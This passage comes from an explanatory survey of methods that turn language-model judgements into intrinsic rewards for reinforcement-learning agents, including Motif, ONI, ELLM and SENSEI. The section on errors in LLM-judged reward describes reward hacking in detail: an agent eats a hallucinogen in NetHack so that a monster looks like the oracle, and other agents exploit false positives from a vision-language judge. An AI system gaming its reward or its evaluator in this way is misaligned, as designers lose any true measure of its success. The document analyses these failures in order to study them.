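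### Game score, staircases and the oracle

Klissarov and colleagues compared Motif with training on the task reward alone and with training on the task reward plus an RND bonus. They used the same PPO-based agent throughout and averaged their main results over ten runs.

On the score task, the agent trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward scored higher than the agent trained on the game score itself. Combining the two rewards raised the score further, while RND gave little benefit. These results appear as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

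An agent can outscore one trained directly on the score because training doesn't necessarily find the highest-scoring policy. The score-trained agent earned points for reaching new levels and for the gold it found there, so it descended quickly and then met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent with only Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and lived longer. The agent with both rewards used its better fighting skills to go deeper and collect more gold, but it died sooner than the agent with only Motif's reward.

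But Motif's reward uses some information about the score. The prompt names several things that earn points, and the messages come from agents that had trained on the score. The result is therefore evidence that the LLM's judgements made good play easier to learn, but not that an LLM could have guided the agent equally well without this information.

The player starts the game with a pet. The agent trained on the score killed it in 99.4% of games, because doing so earns points and stops the pet from killing monsters the agent could kill for points. The agent trained only on Motif's reward killed it in 33.4% of games, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. Klissarov and colleagues interpret this as closer to human intuition. The threshold removes penalties for harming a pet, so the lower figure may simply reflect that the agent no longer gained points by killing it.

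The other four tasks give a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and nothing before that:

- **Second dungeon level.** Motif learned faster than the other methods, but RND had a higher success rate at the end of training.
- **Third and fourth levels.** Agents trained on the task reward alone or with RND never succeeded. Motif's reward alone led to substantial success, and adding the task reward improved it further. In these tests without a task reward, the game continued after the agent reached the goal and ended only when it died.
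- **The oracle.** The agent has to find a character who lives below the fifth dungeon level. With both rewards, Motif succeeded in about 30% of games, but this does not mean that it usually travelled to the oracle, because the agent had learned to eat a hallucinogen that made another monster look like the oracle.

RND's result on the second level fits its strengths. The first staircase is close enough for an agent to find by moving into unfamiliar territory, and judgements about monsters and gold may even distract the agent. To reach the third or fourth level, it must also survive several fights.

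Klissarov and colleagues tuned the competing methods, which makes the comparison fairer. They tried six bonus weights for RND, and six weights and two values of another setting for each of NovelD and E3B. Neither NovelD nor E3B did better than RND.

Motif still sometimes succeeded, at a lower rate, on a version of the oracle task in which hallucinating no longer counted. Before Motif, no method had been reported to make meaningful progress on the original task without human demonstrations.

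### What the LLM and the count each contribute

To test the LLM's contribution, Klissarov and colleagues gave every message a score of 1, so the agent earned a reward for seeing messages, whatever their content. This version was not competitive with Motif on the score task and made no meaningful progress towards the oracle. The LLM's preferences therefore do more than draw the agent's attention to the message line.

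The version without the LLM may have done better on the staircases. Klissarov and colleagues write that some competing methods improved on the fourth-level task when they also had the task reward, but don't say which ones in the text. They report elsewhere that RND never succeeded there and that NovelD and E3B had no advantage over RND. The improvement therefore probably came from the version without the LLM, so rewarding any varied set of messages may already help an agent descend.

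The count is at least as important. When Klissarov and colleagues set its exponent to zero, so that repeated messages kept their full reward, Motif failed on the score task. The LLM's preferences favoured interacting with armour and weapons, which makes sense for a human player. But the agent had no actions for using these objects in this task, so it kept returning to them without making progress. Dividing by the count removes the incentive for such a loop without correcting the LLM's judgement.

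Motif needs both the count and the LLM's preferences on the score task, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the gain. The count limits the reward for repetition, and the LLM's preferences determine which messages are worth seeing. Motif was much less sensitive to other settings, including the threshold and the choice of nonzero exponent. It scored best when the task reward and the intrinsic reward had similar weights. As the weight of the task reward increased, performance fell towards that of the agent trained on the score alone.

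Zheng and colleagues provide further evidence that the count matters. They replaced the LLM with a simple measure of similarity between each message and a written goal. It adds up lists of numbers that represent the words in each text and compares the two sums. With the same division by the cube of the episodic count, this reward matched or came close to Motif on the score task and three sparse-reward tasks. Without the count, its success rate was zero on all three sparse-reward tasks.

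A crude preference for relevant words, combined with the count, can produce much of the benefit on these tasks. This is consistent with the failure of the version with equal scores, because word similarity still separates messages about monsters and stairs from irrelevant ones. The comparison casts doubt on how much of Motif's performance depends on the LLM's detailed reasoning about NetHack.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues later tried to replace the count with preferences from the LLM. They showed it pairs of sequences instead of pairs of single observations and asked it to avoid sequences with repetition. An agent trained on these preferences performed about as well as one with the count. But this worked only if the LLM kept judging new experience during training and the reward depended on earlier observations. When they collected all the preferences in advance, as Motif does, performance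 collapsed. For Motif's fixed reward model, the count is therefore a simple substitute for a memory of what has already happened.

Klissarov and colleagues also found that performance barely changed when they cut the 500,000 pairs to about 100,000, but collapsed when they kept only a few tens of thousands. They removed pairs according to the score of the games they came from, so the test does not separate the effect of fewer pairs from that of less varied or less skilled play.

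### Earlier credit for useful events

Klissarov and colleagues explain Motif's advantage partly by when the reward arrives. Suppose a closed door leads to an unexplored area 50 steps away. A novelty bonus rewards the agent when it reaches that area. The agent then has to learn that opening the door made the reward possible, which requires propagating the reward back through its value estimates over 50 steps. Working out which earlier actions contributed to a later reward is called the credit assignment problem.

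Motif can reward the agent as soon as a door opens, because the LLM has learned from human writing that doors usually lead somewhere. Klissarov and colleagues call this an anticipatory reward and compare it to a value function, which Ng, Harada and Russell had suggested using as the potential in reward shaping.

The messages with the highest scores support this account. Some report direct successes, such as killing monsters and descending stairs, while others report opening a door, moving a boulder out of the way or finding a hidden passage. However, one reports only a wall, and Klissarov and colleagues noticed that the LLM tended to prefer longer messages. The reward model has therefore learned to reward some steps that can lead to later progress, but it has also learned some irrelevant preferences.

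Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a small grid world like DoorKey. A reward model trained on an LLM's preferences gave high rewards for picking up the key and opening the door. An agent trained with these rewards reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal.

They also compared such reward models with value functions from agents at different stages of training. In three environments, the correlation was stronger for better-trained agents, and stronger than the correlation between those agents' value functions and the task reward. For the word-guessing game Wordle, they wrote a nearly optimal policy by hand and found that its value function correlated almost perfectly with the LLM-based reward.

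These results make the explanation plausible, but they do not establish how much early credit contributes to Motif's gains in NetHack. The agent in the grid world might have benefited from any reward for the key and the door, including a hand-written one. On the score task, where the agent already receives frequent rewards, better survival may matter more than earlier credit. A more direct test would remove the messages about doors and passages from Motif's reward and measure how much of the gain remains.

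### LLM size and knowledge of the game

An LLM can give useful preferences only if it knows something about the events it compares. Klissarov and colleagues first checked this by asking two models what NetHack was. Llama 2 70B described the game and its goal in detail, while FLAN-T5 XXL, an older model, called it a first-person shooter.

They then trained agents with preferences from versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Larger versions led to higher success rates on the task of reaching the third dungeon level. The largest also led to much more consistent success on the oracle task, but that is weak evidence of better judgement because agents could succeed by hallucinating. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the newer Llama 3.1, they found no significant difference between the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the score and oracle tasks.

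In another experiment, Klissarov and colleagues removed the prompt's sentence of advice about the score, monsters, gold and stairs. They call the result a zero-knowledge prompt, although it still names NetHack and asks the LLM to state the game's goal. Agents trained only on the intrinsic reward from this prompt still performed well on the score task, so the LLM could supply many of the relevant preferences from its own knowledge. Restoring the sentence improved performance significantly. Rewording the full prompt made no significant difference on this task, but it changed how agents approached the oracle task.

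### Steering the agent by changing the prompt

Because the reward comes from written instructions, a designer can change the agent's behaviour by asking the LLM for different preferences. Klissarov and colleagues wrote three new instructions, collected a new set of preferences for each, and trained the agents again. The table gives the improvement over the zero-knowledge prompt on the measure each instruction targets, averaged over five runs.

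| Agent | Instruction to the LLM | Improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Prefer more gold, without fighting or descending | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
| Descender | Prefer going deeper, without fighting or collecting gold | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
| Monster Slayer | Prefer combat, without collecting gold or descending | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

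All three intervals lie above zero, so the instructions had a measurable effect. The improvement in descents is much smaller than the other two. An agent can fight or pick up gold on its current level, but to descend repeatedly it has to find each staircase and survive on the way, which may be difficult if its reward discourages it from learning to fight.

The scores changed in ways that mostly fit the instructions. For the Gold Collector, messages about finding gold and hearing someone count money rose in the ranking. Messages about doors rose too, perhaps because a room behind a door might contain gold. For the Descender, the reward model gave higher scores to messages about doors and about changing places with a pet, which the LLM may have treated as a sign of movement.

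The Monster Slayer's reward model ranked messages about hitting a newt, missing a newt and being hit by a goblin highly, all of which indicate that the agent is fighting, whether or not it is winning. The game's request to confirm an attack on the player's little dog also rose in the ranking, although messages about harming pets had ranked near the bottom under the default prompt. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this to the instruction, which recommends combat regardless of the target.

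The improvements measure only the behavior each instruction encouraged, so they don't show whether the agent avoided what the instruction prohibited. The threshold also limits how strongly a prohibition can discourage behavior. If the LLM consistently rejects messages about combat, their scores can fall below the median, and the agent then earns nothing for fighting but isn't penalized for it. A Gold Collector may therefore still fight whenever a monster blocks its way to the gold.

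## Other ways to turn an LLM's judgement into reward

Motif needs a large and varied collection of game messages before it can train an agent. Zheng and colleagues object that these messages came from agents trained on the in-game score, which gives frequent rewards. A designer working on a sparse-reward task, such as reaching the fourth dungeon level, would therefore need a second, dense reward for the same game. Many environments have no such reward, which is why the designer wants an intrinsic one.

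Zheng and colleagues therefore had the LLM judge messages while the agent trained. Other researchers instead asked the LLM to suggest goals, rate actions or compare images.

### Labelling messages during training

Zheng and colleagues' system, ONI, runs 480 copies of NetHack on one machine and an LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, on another. When the agent meets an unlabelled message, ONI adds it to a queue, and the LLM labels the newest messages first. The agent keeps playing and learning in the meantime, so using the LLM slows the system by only 5% to 20%.

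A training run lasts 2 billion steps and takes 19 to 20 hours. In that time the LLM, running on one graphics processor, labels about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the agent's observations. Labelling every observation at that rate would take more than five years. But many messages recur, and ONI can reuse their stored labels, so the labels cover more than 0.04% of the agent's experience.

ONI prompts the LLM to recall what it knows about NetHack, analyse one message and decide whether it is helpful for making progress. Only extremely helpful messages get a label of 1, and neutral or lukewarm ones get 0. The prompt keeps Motif's sentence of advice about the score, monsters, gold and stairs, and adds four worked examples. In these examples, finding five gold pieces counts as helpful and a closed door does not. ONI no longer needs agents trained on the score, but it still relies on hints about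 what earns points.

### A table, a classifier and a ranking

Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning the LLM's answers into a reward:

- The lookup version stores each label in a table. A message earns its stored label, or 0 if the LLM has not reached it yet.
- The classifier version trains a small network on the labels to estimate the probability that a message is helpful. The reward is 1 if the estimate is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so a new message can earn a reward if it resembles helpful ones.
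- The ranking version has the LLM compare pairs of messages, as in Motif, and trains a network to score them. Because new comparisons keep arriving, ONI normalises the scores with a running mean and standard deviation.

Only the ranking version can give a rare artefact a higher reward than a few gold pieces, since the other two give each a reward of 1. All three divide the reward by the cube of the episodic count, as Motif does.

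Zheng and colleagues ran each method five times on four of Motif's tasks: the score, the third and fourth dungeon levels, and the oracle. Agents trained on the task reward alone failed completely on the three sparse tasks. The classifier version matched Motif on every task except the oracle, where it still did well. The lookup version did slightly worse than the classifier throughout, and ranking brought no significant gain over it. In a further test without any task reward, the classifier version beat Motif on three of four measures of progress (experience level, dungeon level, gold and the number of places explored).

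A yes-or-no label thus seems to be enough for the beginning of NetHack. Zheng and colleagues suggest that their agents saw only a small fraction of the game's possible messages, and that finer distinctions may help where messages are more varied. The limited range of messages would also explain why a plain table works so well. The message about finding a hidden passage, for example, has the same wording in every game, so the LLM has to judge it only once.

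When Zheng and colleagues ran the LLM on four graphics processors instead of one, it labelled far more messages, but the agents' performance on these tasks did not change significantly. When they kept only a random 1% of the labels, the lookup version's performance dropped sharply, while the classifier version did about as well as before because it could generalise from the remaining labels. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for ONI because a larger LLM had made no significant difference in their rerun of Motif.

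The choice of messages can matter more than their number. In one test of the ranking version, ONI kept only one copy of each message, leaving about 70,000 to draw pairs from, and the agent failed to learn. NetHack's message line is often blank, but the blank message appeared in only about one pair in 35,000. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the reward model therefore had too little data on the messages the agent saw most often. When ONI kept every copy, common messages appeared in many pairs and the agent learned.

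### How far word similarity goes

The word-similarity reward that came close to Motif also came close to ONI. Zheng and colleagues call it ELLM-BoW, where BoW stands for "bag of words". If e(x) is the sum of the vectors (lists of numbers) for the words in a text x, the reward for a message m and a goal text g is

r_intrinsic(m) = cos(e(m), e(g))/N_ep(m)³

The cosine is 1 if the two sums point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The goal text was the sentence of advice from Motif's prompt, so messages that share its words about monsters, gold and stairs get a higher reward. On these tasks, a designer can get most of the benefit of the LLM methods from one well-chosen sentence, without running an LLM, as long as the reward still includes the episodic count.

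To find a case where the LLM does matter, Zheng and colleagues tested two opposite goals. One favoured combat and ruled out collecting gold, and the other did the reverse. Agents rewarded by word similarity collected almost the same amount of gold and killed almost the same number of monsters under both goals. Adding up word vectors discards word order, so a text that forbids gold still counts as a text about gold. ONI's agents, by contrast, each concentrated on the goal they were given.

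The test was easier for ONI because its prompts contained worked examples that Zheng and colleagues had relabelled for each goal, so the prompt for the combat agent directly marked gold as unhelpful. They also did not try leaving the prohibition out of the goal text, which is the obvious fix for word similarity. The experiment shows that a sum of word vectors cannot represent "but not", but it does not show whether such a sum could distinguish a text that only mentions combat from one that only mentions gold.

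### Goals proposed by an LLM

ELLM-BoW is a simplified form of ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), which Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, designed for agents that explore before they have a task. In the original method, the goals change with the agent's situation:

1. A program describes the current state in words, including the objects in view, the agent's possessions and whether it is hungry.
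2. The LLM receives this description with a list of possible verbs and answers the question "What do you do?" with several suggestions, such as "chop tree".
3. After the agent acts, the program describes what happened. A second language model turns the description and each suggestion into vectors.
4. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between the description and any suggestion, or zero if no similarity exceeds a threshold.

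ELLM removes a suggestion once the agent has achieved it in the current episode. Without this rule, the agent only repeated a few easy goals.

Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and the game tracks 22 achievements. In the original game, a single "do" action means eat, attack or chop, depending on what is in front of the player. They replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns, which increased the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical ones, such as drinking a furnace. They also made enemies easier to defeat and reduced the materials needed to build a table. They used Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021, as the LLM.

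Without any task reward, ELLM's agents learned to unlock about six achievements per episode. Agents with RND, or with a bonus for distance from other recent states, unlocked fewer than three. Agents rewarded for each new verb-noun combination, sensible or not, that they carried out in front of the right object also unlocked fewer than three. This last comparison best isolates the LLM's contribution, because both methods describe actions in words and reward each goal once per episode, but only ELLM uses an LLM to choose the goals. Agents with an exact, hand-written reward for sensible goals unlocked about nine achievements.

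The table gives the share of Codex's suggestions that fell into each category, and the share of the goals for which the agent earned a reward.

| Kind of goal | Example | Suggested | Rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | Chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation | Mine stone without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Nonsensical | Mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Ruled out by the game | Place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

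Many bad suggestions were harmless because the agent could not achieve them. But nonsensical suggestions made up about a third of the rewarded goals, because the agent could earn a reward by attempting the action in front of the named object. Missing suggestions can do more lasting harm. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone, so ELLM gave the agent no reason to learn this step.

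Some of the common sense came from Du and colleagues rather than from Codex. Their prompt contained two worked examples with seven suggestions, which accounted for six of the ten good actions that earned the agent rewards. In a follow-up, they cut the examples to two suggestions and added written instructions. The share of sensible suggestions fell to 34.1%, and nonsensical goals rose to 54.8% of rewarded goals, but the agent explored about as well as before. An agent can evidently still explore despite many useless rewards, as long as it receives each only once per episode and enough useful ones remain.

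Du and colleagues then tested whether this exploration helped with seven specific tasks, such as attacking a cow or making a wooden sword. Training the same agent further on a task worked badly for every method, and the agent often unlearned its earlier skills. Du and colleagues suspect that the agent came to expect frequent rewards and abandoned its usual actions when rewards became rare. Training a new agent that took half of its exploratory actions from the old one, instead of choosing them at random, worked better. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks, though results varied widely between tasks and runs. The best version also received the list of subgoals for each task.

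Their second environment, Housekeep, is a simulated home in which a robot has to put misplaced objects where people would keep them. Du and colleagues used four rooms with five misplaced objects each. They asked an LLM, text-davinci-002, a yes-or-no question about every combination of object and location, and stored the answers for reuse. The robot earned a reward for picking up an object that was in the wrong place and for putting it somewhere the LLM had judged suitable.

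The LLM rejected at least 87% of the wrong locations in every room. It accepted 86% and 88% of the right ones in the first two rooms, but only 50% and 67% in the others. Before any training on the real task, ELLM outperformed the novelty methods in three of the four rooms, and its success rates were much higher in the first two. This is weak evidence, from only four rooms, that better judgements lead to better exploration. Some of the LLM's "errors" were matters of taste, such as accepting a vase on the living-room table, which was wrong according to the official answers.

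ELLM needs a text description of every state and action. In both environments, Du and colleagues took these from the simulator's internal data. In Crafter, they also trained a network to write the descriptions, using 847 human and 900 synthetic captions. Exploration with this network was worse but still relatively good. The LLM must also propose goals for each new situation, which Zheng and colleagues consider infeasible over billions of NetHack observations.

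*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) develops the same idea for agents that learn a predictive model of their environment. Its method, DLLM, gives GPT-4 a caption of the agent's observation and asks for five goals. In Crafter, DLLM outperformed agents that didn't use language and methods in which an LLM chose the actions. It beat one of these methods, SPRING, by a significant margin after 5 million steps.

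### Ratings for actions and states

A designer can also ask the LLM for a number directly. In *Intrinsic Language-Guided Exploration for Complex Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, Triantafyllidis, Christianos and Li (2023) had GPT-4 rate every action available in a state from 0 to 1. Their method, IGE-LLMs, uses the reward

r = r_task + λ·w·f(s,a)

where f(s,a) is GPT-4's rating of action a in state s, λ is a fixed scale and w falls linearly during training. A table stores the ratings, so the method queries GPT-4 only once per state. The falling weight is meant to keep GPT-4's mistakes from shaping the final policy. It also limits another problem. No rating is negative, so if the episode ends at the goal, an agent can collect more of them by taking longer to get there.

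The first test was DeepSea, a square grid that closely resembles the corridor with 20 junctions. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves either straight down or diagonally down to the right. The goal in the bottom right corner gives a reward of 1, and every other square in the bottom row gives a penalty of 1. A single step straight down puts the goal out of reach. On an 8-by-8 grid, an agent that moves at random makes all seven correct moves once in 128 attempts on average. On the largest grid, 192 by 192, it would have to make 191 correct moves in a row.

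IGE-LLMs did well on all four grid sizes. A count bonus also mostly did well, while ICM and RND struggled on the larger grids. GPT-4's task was simple, because the prompt contained the positions of the agent and the goal, and the diagonal move is always right. Yet a program that always took GPT-4's highest-rated action made significant errors. An agent that also learns from the task reward can correct such errors, provided it reaches the goal before the ratings lose their weight.

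The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to retrieve a vial, place it in a rack and move it onto a conveyor belt. The arm already had seven separately trained skills, and the agent had to learn which one to use each second. It received a reward of 1 only for completing the whole sequence. GPT-4 read a description of which objects were present and rated the seven skills. To keep the comparison fair, Triantafyllidis and colleagues gave the other methods the same information, encoded as binary values.

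IGE-LLMs clearly outperformed the count bonus, ICM, RND and the task reward alone over five runs. Triantafyllidis and colleagues also tested the trained agents on seven versions of the task, from short to long, with errors of up to 2 cm in the positions the robot perceived. They report high success rates for IGE-LLMs at every length and noise level, while the agents with the task reward alone, RND or a count bonus almost never completed the four longest versions. Changing λ from 0.001 to 0.1 made little difference, but setting it to 1 affected results on the robot task. Since the agent chose among ready-made skills, the experiment tests whether GPT-4 can put steps in a sensible order, not whether its ratings can teach a robot to grasp.

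Quadros and colleagues had LLaMA 3.2 rate states instead of actions in DoorKey, and added its scores to a novelty bonus. The bonus came from a variational autoencoder, a network that summarises each state as a probability distribution, and measures how far this distribution lies from a standard one. Like IGE-LLMs, the method stores the LLM's answers and reuses them when the same prompt recurs. But it has no count or falling weight to reduce the LLM's score, so an agent that stands still with the key in view earns the same score on every step.

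Averaged over three runs, the combination reached a reward of about 0.3 to 0.4, while the novelty bonus alone reached 0.2 to 0.3. This gap is smaller than the differences between runs. With novelty alone, one run reached about 0.7 and another stayed near zero. Quadros and colleagues also claim in their summary that the combination beat the LLM's score alone and an agent without any bonus, but they show no learning curves for either, so the experiment cannot show what the LLM's score contributes by itself.

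### Comparing images

Motif, ONI and ELLM depend on text, which most cameras and robots do not provide. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) replaced Motif's messages with images. It showed GPT-4 pairs of images, asked which was more interesting, and trained a small network to score images in line with those preferences. This score is called r_sem. The images came from an agent that had explored without a task, using the disagreement between several predictive models as its bonus.

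SENSEI's agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what its actions will lead to, and uses the predictions for practice. The world model also learns to predict r_sem, so the agent can judge imagined situations as well as real ones. A second reward, r_dis, is the disagreement between eight predictive models. In one of the two environments, a simulated robot arm at a desk, the agent learned from

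r = r_sem, if r_sem is below its 75th percentile
r = 0.1·r_sem + r_dis, otherwise

The agent first looks for an interesting situation, such as having its gripper at the drawer, and then gets most of its reward for trying things whose results it cannot yet predict. Sancaktar and colleagues took this two-stage idea from Go-Explore. When the two rewards had fixed weights, the agent's behaviour depended heavily on those weights, and too much weight on r_sem kept it occupied with the drawer, the buttons and one block.

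The other environment was MiniHack, a set of small tasks built from NetHack. Two tasks were used: in one, the agent has to use a key to leave a room, and in the other, it has to find a key and open a chest. Over ten runs without a task reward, SENSEI's agent picked up keys, opened doors and completed both tasks more often than Plan2Explore, a similar agent that learns from disagreement alone.

An agent that learned only from r_sem often carried the key to the chest and then stayed beside it, because GPT-4's preferences gave that state a high reward and opening the chest would have ended the episode. The reward for disagreement gave SENSEI's agent an incentive to try the key. This reward serves the same purpose as the episodic count in Motif and ONI, but it doesn't require messages that a program can count.

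At the desk, SENSEI's agent touched or moved most objects more often than the Plan2Explore or RND agents did. This result comes from three runs of a million steps each. The Plan2Explore agent mostly stretched the arm, sometimes accidentally closing a cabinet or knocking a block off the table.

Exploration with SENSEI also helped the agent learn the MiniHack tasks later. Starting with the world model from 500,000 steps of exploration, it learned both tasks faster than with Plan2Explore's world model or from scratch. PPO, which has no world model, needed more than 20 million steps to solve the key-and-door task reliably. Much of SENSEI's lead over PPO comes from having a world model, so Plan2Explore is the fairer comparison. Even then, SENSEI has the advantage of an earlier round of exploration, which supplied the images for GPT-4.

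To prepare the desk annotations, Sancaktar and colleagues used hand-written rules to select 200,000 pairs with enough contrast between interesting and dull images. They asked GPT-4 about each pair from two camera angles and kept the 70% on which its answers agreed. At the prices they report, these queries would cost about $1,200. In MiniHack, GPT-4 sometimes refused to judge images of the default character, perhaps because the character's horned helmet looked demonic, so the researchers replaced it with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt.

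The prompt for the desk also listed examples of interesting behaviour, such as holding an object or opening the drawer, so Sancaktar and colleagues tried a version in which GPT-4 wrote its own description, based on the scene, of what would be worth exploring. The agent interacted with the objects about as often as before, so the list was not necessary. But it interacted with them more often when hand-written rules replaced GPT-4 as the judge. Sancaktar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's judgements were a noisier signal than the rules, and they expect the method to improve with better models.

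### Choosing between numbers, preferences, code and similarity

These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the environments, LLMs and learning algorithms differ. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared four general ways of getting a reward from an LLM. The LLM can give an observation a numerical score, as in IGE-LLMs. It can state a preference between two observations, as in Motif and SENSEI. It can write a program that computes the reward from variables such as the agent's position. Finally, the designer can use a model's internal vectors to measure how similar an observation is to a written goal, much as ELLM does after the LLM has proposed goals.

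They concluded that preferences were the most widely applicable of the four. A program takes little compute to run on every step, but Zheng and colleagues point out that the LLM needs the environment's source code or a detailed description of its variables to write one. They also find it unclear how such a program would handle images or free text. Preferences need only two observations that the LLM can read or see. But ONI's simpler yes-or-no labels did just as well as preferences in early NetHack.

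MaestroMotif, a 2025 successor to Motif, uses preferences to train several skills instead of one general tendency. The designer describes each skill in words, and the LLM's preferences produce a separate reward for it. The LLM also writes code that decides when each skill starts and stops. For a new task, the LLM writes a program that combines the trained skills, so the agent doesn't need a new reward.

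## Errors in LLM-judged reward and how agents exploit them

Motif's agent reached a 30% success rate on the oracle task by hallucinating in the game rather than by exploring the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues inspected its games and found that it almost never went past the first level.

### How the agent met the oracle on the first level

The environment declares the task complete and gives the reward of 50 when the oracle's symbol is on a square near the agent. But it checks the symbols as the player sees them, and a hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures. The oracle's symbol can therefore appear on a level without the oracle.

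The agent learned to make this happen:

1. It survives on the first level, for thousands of turns if necessary, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate.
3. It finds another monster and stands next to it without attacking, although it would normally fight.
4. It waits while the monster's appearance keeps changing, for example into a yeti, until the monster looks like the oracle.

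The agent can complete the last step without being attacked, as one of the project's two lead researchers explained in a later online discussion. Pressing Enter changes the hallucination without passing a turn, so the agent can stand beside a monster and keep pressing Enter while the monster cannot act. If a hallucination can take 400 equally likely forms, 1,000 presses would show the agent the oracle about 92% of the time. If each change took a turn, the agent would need about 140 turns beside the monster for a 30% chance of seeing the oracle, which would probably be too dangerous to work often.

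### A faulty task reward and a capable agent

The mistake was in the task reward, which treated the appearance of the oracle as proof that the agent had found it. The LLM's preferences were not obviously wrong. They favoured killing monsters, and two of the highest-scoring messages were offers of a corpse to eat, which is sensible because the player can starve. Motif's reward probably helped the agent learn to survive, fight and eat, and the agent needed all three skills to exploit the mistake in the task reward.

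Once the agent had succeeded this way by accident, the task reward strongly reinforced the behaviour. With this task's weights, a success adds 500 to the agent's reward, while a new message with a score of 1.2 adds 0.12. Potential-based shaping and EIPO would not have prevented the hack, because both preserve the task reward as the designer wrote it.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", which they define as unwanted behaviour that appears when an agent optimises the sum of two rewards but not when it optimises either one alone. The agent trained only on the task reward never learned to hallucinate the oracle, and the agent trained only on Motif's reward played cautiously and fought well.

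The first half of that comparison is weaker than it sounds. The agent with only the task reward behaved acceptably because it never learned to earn that reward. Hallucinating the oracle earns as much task reward as visiting it, so a more capable agent might have found the same trick without an LLM's help. Each reward alone was harmless only in that it did not lead these particular agents to the hack. An agent that maximised the task reward perfectly would not necessarily behave as intended.

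The experiment shows that testing each reward separately can miss a failure that appears when a designer adds them together. It covers only one task in one game, so it can't establish how common such failures are. Klissarov and colleagues suspect the same thing could happen to chat systems, but they did not test this. They also did not give an agent the same survival skills in another way, such as through human demonstrations. If such an agent also learned the hack, the cause would be added competence in general, and the LLM's reward would be only one source of it.

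### A reworded prompt and a corrected task

Klissarov and colleagues then reworded the prompt that asks the LLM for its preferences. They called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the LLM to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement with respect to the goal. They left the advice about score, monsters, gold and stairs unchanged. With this prompt, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and find the real oracle.

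The new wording doesn't mention hallucination or the oracle, so a designer could not have predicted this change by reading the two prompts. The rewording changed the LLM's preferences, which changed the reward model and, in turn, what the agent learned first. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that it had no such effect on the score task because many kinds of behaviour can earn that reward. Finding no hack with one prompt therefore gives a designer little assurance about another prompt that means nearly the same.

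Correcting the task reward is a more direct remedy than searching for a prompt that happens to work. When hallucinating no longer counted as success, Motif still solved the task using both the task reward and its own intrinsic reward, though less often than it solved the original. With its intrinsic reward alone, it did only slightly better than the competing methods. Klissarov and colleagues expect that a prompt about the oracle would help, since the oracle appears in only one of two branches of the dungeon.

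### When the judge itself is wrong

In the oracle task, the agent exploited an error in the designer's test. An agent can also exploit errors made by the model that judges its behaviour. The judge can reward an event that does not deserve it (a false positive) or fail to reward one that does (a missed success).

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm on Assemble-Nut, a task that requires picking up a nut and placing it on a peg. The only reward during training came from Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text as input. At every step, the model received the instruction and frames from the attempt so far, and answered 1 if it judged the task complete and 0 if not. Over five runs, this reward rose, but true success, which the simulator recorded separately, stayed at zero.

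Gumbsch and colleagues also measured the judge's errors on clips from expert demonstrations. It accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished, but only 0.6% of those in which the nut was already on the peg. If these rates held during training, an agent would receive an average reward of 0.053 per step while the task was unfinished and 0.006 per step once it was finished. The reward would then favour failure by a factor of almost nine, even before the agent learned which unfinished positions the judge accepts most often.

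### Why false positives do more harm than missed successes

Suppose an agent has 100 steps and can enter one of two corridors. The left corridor leads past a key to a goal with a task reward of 1, and a correct judge would give 0.5 for the key. The right corridor is a dead end, where a correct judge would give no reward. Ignoring discounting, the left corridor is worth 1.5 and the right is worth 0.

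If the judge misses the key, the left corridor is still worth 1 and remains the better choice, but the agent loses a useful hint and has to find the goal as it would without a judge. If the judge instead gives 0.05 for every step in the dead end, the agent can collect that reward 100 times. The right corridor is then worth up to 5, and the best policy is to stay there, even though each mistaken reward is only a tenth the size of the missed one.

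A false positive can also slow learning when the agent receives it only once per episode. Suppose the dead end gives a single reward of 0.3, so the left corridor is still better. If random play reaches this reward in one episode out of four and the key in one out of a thousand, the agent would collect the false reward about 250 times before first reaching the key. By then it has learned to turn right, so it will reach the key even less often. Training makes the agent seek out false positives, but it does not increase missed successes in the same way.

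The asymmetry holds only if the agent has another reward to learn from. If the judge provides the only reward and misses every success, the agent learns nothing, however few false positives the judge produces.

### Comparison with an ordinary exploration bonus

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, compared VLM rewards with DEIR, a novelty bonus. They gave the agent a written walkthrough and rewarded it for behaviour that matched the current instruction, measured by the cosine similarity between the model's embeddings of the images and the text. One judge, Pixl2R, used only the latest frame, while the other, ELLM-, used a series of recent frames. ELLM- is based on ELLM but takes its goals from the walkthrough instead of an LLM.

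The table gives the agents' scores, which combine their success rates on all the instructions in each environment. All agents used PPO. The MiniGrid task was to touch several objects in the right order.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
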